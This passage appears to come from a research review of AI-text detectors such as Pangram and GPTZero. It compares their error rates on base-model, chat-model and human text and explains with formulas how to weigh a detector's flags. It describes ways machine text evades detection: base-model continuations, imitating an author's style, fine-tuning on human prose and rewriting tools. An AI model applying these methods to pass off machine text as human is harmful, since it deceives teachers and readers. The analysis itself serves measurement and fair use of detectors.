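The human scores are probably too high for a fair comparison. The collection includes the sources of many of the human texts, such as the essay website and Reddit, so it may contain some of the human continuations in full. Opinion pieces, whose source it covers less well, showed the smallest difference in density between people and models. This problem does not affect the comparison between base and chat text, though a base model that reproduces a memorised passage would also score highly. A high overlap shows that similar wording exists elsewhere, but it does not establish that a person wrote the text or that it reads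 naturally.

### Single-sentence openings

The commercial detectors give similar results when the openings are much shorter. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cut each of 256 human-written passages to its first sentence and had the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B continue it. The passages came from two collections used for testing detectors and included news, Wikipedia articles, book summaries and scientific abstracts. GPTZero and Pangram then scored only the new text. The table gives the average probability of human authorship that each detector assigned to Llama's continuations.

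| Llama 3 8B | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Chat version | 30.3% | 17.1% |

These are averages of the detectors' probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of flagged texts above. An average of 30.3% could mean that GPTZero gave most texts an intermediate probability of being human-written, or that it gave about three in ten a high probability and the rest a low one.

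The pattern was similar for Qwen3 and for 256 openings that a language model wrote. These openings made the continuations look only slightly less human, so the base models' high scores do not depend on a human having written the first sentence.

Xu and colleagues also trained the chat models further on educational web pages, using ordinary next-token prediction. This restored much of the human score. The detectors and the openings stayed the same, so the change must have come from the models' weights. Both detectors apparently respond to an effect of post-training that more pretraining-style training can largely undo.

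### Closeness to human text or gaps in the training data

Detectors may miss base models' text because it is closer to human text, which is the goal of pretraining. Or they may miss it because developers trained the detectors on chat models' text. In that case, base models' text could be quite unlike human writing in ways the detectors weren't trained to pick up.

Gaps in training data cannot explain every result. Binoculars is not trained on labelled examples, but it also flagged chat text more often than base text in the study by Anand and colleagues. The reason must lie in the texts themselves, most likely in chat models' bias toward likely tokens, which people and plainly sampled base models lack.

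But closeness to human text does not seem enough to explain the detection rates either. Base text scored well below human text on the overlap measures, even allowing for the inflated human scores, yet Pangram classified more than 90% of it as human. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers also detected grammatical differences between base and human text, though less easily than those between chat and human text.

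A more direct test is to train a detector on text from base models and see whether it learns to recognise such text. Basani and Chen (2025) did this in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* with a detector called DivEye. It uses GPT-2 to measure each token's surprisal, which is how improbable the token is given the text before it. It then computes nine statistics, including the average surprisal, its spread and how irregularly it rises and falls. A classifier made of decision trees learns which combinations indicate machine-written text. The method is based on the idea that people mix routine phrases with sudden odd choices, so surprisal varies more in their writing than in a model's.

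Basani and Chen collected text on various subjects, generated with various sampling settings, from eight versions of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model, instruction-tuned versions, reasoning models and models trained with RLVR. They trained one detector on three-quarters of the text from all eight versions, balanced with human text, and tested it on the remaining quarter of each version's text. Its accuracy was lowest on the base model's text, at 97.33%, and reached 100% for the versions trained with DPO and for the reasoning models.

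No amount of training could have produced such high accuracy if the base model's text had been practically the same as human text. The result is therefore good evidence that missing training examples explain much of the commercial detectors' failure. The small advantage for later stages is weaker evidence that base text is harder to detect. An accuracy of 97.33% is consistent with four errors in 150 texts. If two versions were equally easy to detect and the detector made four errors across 150 texts from each, all four would fall on the same version by chance about one time in eight.

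The mixed sampling settings may have made the base model's text easier to detect, because sampling at a low temperature or excluding the least likely tokens removes some of the variation that the text shares with human writing. The detector had also been trained on other text from the same base model, an advantage that a commercial detector may not have.

Basani and Chen's other tests, on MAGE, suggest how much this advantage matters. MAGE is a public benchmark with text from more than 27 language models, including older base models such as GPT-J and BLOOM-7B. The table gives the AUROC of DivEye and two likelihood methods.

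| Text in DivEye's training data | Text tested | DivEye | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | GPT-J | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Many models | The same models | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Many models, but not BLOOM-7B | BLOOM-7B | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

After training on GPT-J's text, DivEye detected it far better than the likelihood methods did. DivEye did less well when it had to cover many models at once, but text from a base model missing from its training data was barely harder to detect than text from the others. That training data included other base models, so the result does not show that a detector trained only on chat text would do as well.

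DivEye's accuracy came with many false positives. In the test with many models, it wrongly flagged 26% of the human texts, which would be unacceptable in a school. A commercial detector trained on base text would probably catch more of it, but might also have to flag more human writing. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. Chat text has conspicuous traits that even an untrained method can pick up, but a detector has to learn the fainter traits of base text from examples.

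### Differences between the training stages

Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT contributes most to the style that detectors recognise. They inferred this from how much each stage's detection rate fell when they altered the model's internal activity, not from the unaltered models' detection rates. The evidence is clear for Tülu 3, whose SFT version showed by far the strongest effect in most genres, but in Olmo 3 the later stages mostly showed larger effects.

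Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, ran detectors on text from the base version of Llama 7B and from versions after SFT and after reinforcement learning with PPO. The models did two tasks, following general instructions and answering questions from Stack Exchange, many of which involve computer code. The table gives the detectors' AUROC.

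| Task | Detector | Base | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the instruction-following task, the models' text became easier to detect after each stage of post-training, and PPO increased detectability about as much as SFT had. The question-answering task showed no such trend, and Fast-DetectGPT did best there on the base model. Post-training therefore does not make every kind of text easier to detect, and base text is not always hard to detect.

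Each figure comes from only 100 human and 100 machine texts, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.04. The increases for instructions are too large to be chance, but some of the differences on the other task could be. For the instruction task, Xu and Zubiaga compared experts' answers to biomedical questions with the models' responses to everyday requests, so the detectors may have partly picked up the subject rather than the author. The instruction-following models were also trained on preferences from other language models imitating human raters.

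Xu and Zubiaga attribute the higher detection rates after reinforcement learning to longer and more repetitive answers. When asked which soil suits a cactus, the base model wrote six words, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The SFT version wrote 35 words, and the PPO version wrote 85, adding advice on watering and sunlight. On average, SFT made the answers three times as long, and PPO lengthened them further. Both detectors generally did better on longer answers, especially GPTZero.

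The evidence for repetition is less convincing. The share of distinct word sequences in the answers fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after PPO. But longer texts repeat more of their words and phrases, and this measure does not correct for length. The average similarity in meaning between answers hardly changed, at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.07. Karouzos and colleagues, who corrected for length, found that the variety of Olmo 3's wording held steady or rose during post-training.

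Length can explain only part of the difference in detection rates. When Anand and colleagues matched the lengths of their texts, Pangram still flagged chat text more than ten times as often as base text.

### Untested models and longer texts

All these comparisons use open models, most of them with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The companies behind the leading chat models seldom release the base versions, which outside researchers would need to run the same test. Larger base models generally predict human text better, which might make their own text harder to detect. But recent base models have often been trained on instructions and chatbot answers before post-training, and this could make their text easier to detect.

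The texts were also short. The openings ranged from one sentence to about 100 tokens, and the continuations in the study by Anand and colleagues had at most 400 tokens. Over several pages, a base model has more chances to contradict itself or change the subject, and a detector has more evidence. When Basani and Chen cut texts to different lengths, DivEye's AUROC rose from 0.62 with 10 tokens to 0.88 with 256, but they did not report this separately for base models.

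The most striking figures come from only two commercial detectors, tested mainly on English prose. Newer versions may do better, but in a small check in September 2026, Pangram 4 still missed most base-model text (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026, *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*). It detected text from small models more often than text from large ones.

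## What a detector's verdict can show

How reliable a verdict is depends on how often the detector flags human text, how often it misses machine text, and how common machine text is among the texts it checks. Researchers can measure the two error rates on texts of known origin. The share of machine text varies from one classroom or inbox to the next, and the detector has no access to it.

### Error rates on texts of known origin

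Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, measured both kinds of error for three commercial detectors in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long, by 99 well-known writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. For the machine texts, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in that author's style. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a plain request of a few words.

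| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags, 495 human passages | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Misses, 297 plainly prompted texts | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Misses, 297 imitations of an author | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Misses, the 99 scientific imitations | 25 (25%) | 24 (24%) | 29 (29%) |

Imitating an author takes only a few samples of their prose and no technical skill. Imitation worked best for scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations.

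Neither Pangram nor GPTZero falsely flagged any of the 495 passages, so the false-flag rate for each is probably below about 0.6%. At that rate, a detector would have about a 5% chance of getting through 495 independent passages without a false flag. But each author supplied five passages. If a detector's mistakes cluster on particular authors, the test is closer to 99 independent trials, which would rule out only rates above about 3%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by either detector in a smaller check of 200 human texts and 200 machine texts.

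*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago working paper, tested earlier versions of the same detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. The passages came from novels, news, blogs, résumés, product reviews and restaurant reviews. At a score threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of them, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Half of the passages came from novels, yet Originality.ai did far better than in Epoch AI's test, where 16 of its 19 false flags were on fiction. An error rate from one collection of texts may therefore not hold for another, even within a genre.

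Raising a detector's threshold does not always reduce false positives. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.7% for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gives nearly every text an extreme score. When Jabarian and Imas required a rate of at most 0.5%, GPTZero met the limit only by missing all the machine text. Pangram met it while missing less than 0.4% of the machine text.

Both detectors did worse on texts of under 50 words. False positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Pangram missed up to 22% of the machine-written news texts and GPTZero up to 44%, depending on the model. Every news figure is a multiple of one ninth, so these rates probably rest on only nine texts per model. In the other genres, Pangram missed at most 7% and GPTZero at most 20%. The comparison leaves out Originality.ai because it rejected some of the short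 texts.

### Formal human prose

Some detectors do much worse on careful, formal writing. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, reports a detector that assigned 600 formal essays by native English-speaking students a median 99.5% probability of being machine-written. It assigned machine text sampled at a high temperature a median of 10.5%.

Smirnov built this detector by fine-tuning ELECTRA, a small language model. The paper also tests public detectors, including chatgpt-detector-roberta, OpenAI's two older RoBERTa classifiers, RADAR, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. It does not name Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. At a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the reference texts, chatgpt-detector-roberta flagged 56% of the formal essays.

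The explanation starts from the best possible test, which compares two probabilities:

p(text | machine) / p(text | human)

Formal prose is predictable, so a language model gives it a high probability. But people also write a lot of formal prose. A detector that measures only predictability ignores how likely a person is to write the same text, so it mistakes polished human writing for machine text. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT adjust for how predictable each passage should be, and they did not score formal human texts as more machine-like than informal ones.

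How often a detector wrongly flags human writing depends on its threshold. Smirnov's detector flagged 70% of the formal essays at its default threshold, but only 5.5% at one that caught 90% of machine text of a familiar kind. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, it had to flag 69% of formal human writing. This fits the broader results of *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2025), which tested seven detectors from the research literature on unfamiliar models and kinds of text. With false positives limited to 1%, some detectors caught none of the machine text in certain tests.

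The leading commercial detectors do not seem to share this fault. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. GPTZero labelled at least one essay AI-written with high confidence for 0.8% of the people who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. International applicants were falsely flagged no more often than other applicants. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that neither detector flagged any of 306 scholarly abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

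Training may account for the difference. The only remedy that worked for Smirnov was to train the detector on formal human texts, and Pangram's developers search for human texts that their classifier wrongly flags. But in Smirnov's experiments, correcting errors on one group's writing sometimes increased errors on another's. A low error rate on admissions essays is therefore only limited evidence that a detector will make few errors on, say, legal letters or police reports.

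### What a flag is worth

Suppose a teacher runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 99% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If a machine wrote 100 of the essays, the detector flags 99 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays, so 92% of its flags are correct. If a machine wrote only 10 of the essays, the detector flags about 10 of them and about 10 of the 990 human essays, so only half of its flags are correct.

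In general, if s is the share of machine-written texts, h the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flag is right is

s·h / (s·h + (1 − s)·f)

The table applies this formula with a detection rate of 99%.

| False positive rate | 1% machine-written | 10% machine-written | 50% machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.6% | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
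| 4% | 20% | 73% | 96% |

The share of machine-written text can be high. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants that Isley and colleagues studied, although the programme banned AI use. In a supervised exam, the share should be close to zero, so most flags would be false.

Other evidence that an essay is machine-written raises the starting odds, just as a higher share of machine-written essays does. With the 1% false positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by h/f, or 99. If a teacher already thinks the odds are even because the essay cites invented references, a flag raises them to 99 to 1. This calculation is valid only if the other evidence is independent of the flag. A teacher who was suspicious because the essay read like a chatbot's has probably noticed the same style that the detector responds to, so multiplying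 the odds by 99 would count that evidence twice.

Checking more texts produces more false accusations. With a false positive rate of 0.6%, a school that checks 10,000 human-written essays a year should expect about 60 false flags. When Isley and colleagues also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as flags, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold.

### Polishing and drafting

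Even a correct flag does not show that a machine wrote the text from scratch. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of the 306 older abstracts, which people had written about their own research. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles alone, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%. A student who had a chatbot improve a finished draft can therefore get the same verdict as one who had it write the whole essay.

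Gemini's instructions were to make at least some changes and to make the prose sound more human, so this was more than proofreading. Lighter edits may affect a detector's verdict less, but they can still change it. In Smirnov's experiments, minimal grammar corrections to essays by non-native writers raised the estimated probability of machine authorship by 15 to 21 percentage points. Those experiments used research detectors, and the result may not apply to commercial ones.

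Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 15% of them and GPTZero 9%. Pangram's rate varied from 27% in theology to 2% in chemistry. Many of the recent authors probably used a chatbot, at least for editing. Karr and colleagues instead see the variation as a sign that detectors are biased against some fields, but Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so the usual style of those fields is an unlikely cause.

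A flag from a leading detector is good evidence that a text has the style of a chat model, but it doesn't show how the text got that style. Drafts, a revision history or a conversation with the author can help to establish that.

### What a clearance is worth

Suppose again that a machine wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and that the detector clears 891 of the 900 human ones. If it misses 10% of machine text, 10 of the 901 essays it clears are machine-written, or 1.1%. If it misses 90%, 90 of the 981 essays it clears are machine-written, or 9.2%. The share was 10% before the test, so in the second case the teacher learns little from a clearance.

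A detector's miss rate, the share of machine-written text it labels human, depends on how the text was produced. The rate is about 1% for chat text from plain prompts, and at that rate only about 0.1% of essays labeled human would be machine-written. In Epoch AI's test, the miss rate was 10% to 18% for imitations of an author's style. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 90% of base models' continuations.

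Fine-tuning a chat model on human prose can have a similar effect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on up to 2,000 human tweets, at a cost of 3 cents to $26 per model. They call the original models "base models", but all four had already been through post-training. GPTZero's accuracy on an even mix of human tweets and tweets by GPT-4o fell from 95% before the tuning to 49% after it. At an accuracy of about 50%, the detector flags machine tweets about as often as human ones, so its verdict is almost no evidence of who wrote a tweet.

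GPTZero recognised most of the untuned model's tweets, so the shortness of tweets cannot fully explain why it did worse on the tuned model's. Even a classifier that Dawkins and colleagues trained on the tuned GPT-4o's output was right only 72% of the time. Outsiders would seldom have that output to train on.

Detectors are less consistent on chatbot text that software has rewritten to avoid detection. In the Chicago study, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the texts rewritten by StealthGPT, depending on the genre and the model, while Pangram missed at most 5%. Both detectors in the study by Karr and colleagues missed at least 96% of the abstracts rewritten by a different program, Undetectable AI, but the study did not check whether the rewriting had preserved the meaning.

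A verdict that a human wrote the text is strong evidence against the simplest kind of chatbot use, in which someone types a request and submits the reply. It does little to rule out a base model or a model tuned on human prose.

### Counting machine text on the web

Researchers who count AI text across many pages do not need every verdict to be right, because they can correct the total. If machines wrote a share s of the pages, the share that a detector flags is q = s·h + (1 − s)·f, and solving for s gives

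s = (q − f) / (h − f)

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) makes a more elaborate correction of this kind and estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Without the correction, the estimates were substantially too high for the years before commercial language models, when nearly all the flags must have been false.

The Pew Research Center found a lower figure, with signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 random pages from July 2026 (Chavda, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). Among the pages published since ChatGPT's launch, the share was over a third, according to *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026). Pew also sampled pages differently from the study with the higher figure, so the gap between their totals need not come from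 detector errors.

The correction is accurate only if h is, and researchers can measure h only on the kinds of machine text they have. Suppose machines wrote 20% of all pages, and base or tuned models wrote a quarter of those. A detector that catches 99% of ordinary chat text and 10% of text from base and tuned models, and wrongly flags 1% of human text, would flag 16.2% of all pages. Correcting with h = 0.99 gives an estimate of 15.5%, which misses most of the pages by base and tuned models. Flagged pages that people wrote and a chatbot polished have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high as a measure of what machines wrote from scratch.
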